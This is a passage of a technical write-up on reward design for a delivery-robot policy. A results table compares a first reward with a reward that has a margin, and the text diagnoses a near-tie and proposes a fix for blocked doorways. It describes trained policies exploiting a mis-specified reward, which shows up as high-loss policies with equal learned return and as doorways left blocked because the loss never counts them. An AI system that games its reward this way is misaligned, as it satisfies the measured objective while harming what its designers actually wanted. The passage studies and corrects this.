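| Test | First reward | Reward with a margin |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Losses of ten new policies | Six near 0.14, four near 0.57 | All between 0.15 and 0.17 |
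| Predicted learned return | 8.00 | 8.05 |
| Learned returns of the new policies | 7.98 to 8.01 | 8.03 to 8.06 |
| Losses after a 0.1% change to the reward | Five near 0.14, five near 0.57 | All between 0.15 and 0.17 |
| Chosen reward after doubling λ | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Deliveries that block a doorway | About 30% in every run | About 30% in every run |

With the first reward, four of the ten policies do badly on the designer's loss, but all ten earn almost the same learned return, which suggests a near-tie. If the penalty had been too weak, the new policies would have earned clearly more than predicted, and if training had failed, some would have earned clearly less. The small change to the reward also supports this diagnosis. The margin raises the predicted loss by 0.03 but lowers the average loss of the new policies from about 0.31 to about 0.16.

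The blocked doorways occur equally often in every run and under both rewards, and the designer's loss doesn't count them, so more seeds, a larger margin or a higher λ would not help. The team has to add blocked doorways to f and choose the reward again. It then has to repeat the tests, because the best reward under the new loss may lie at a different tie.
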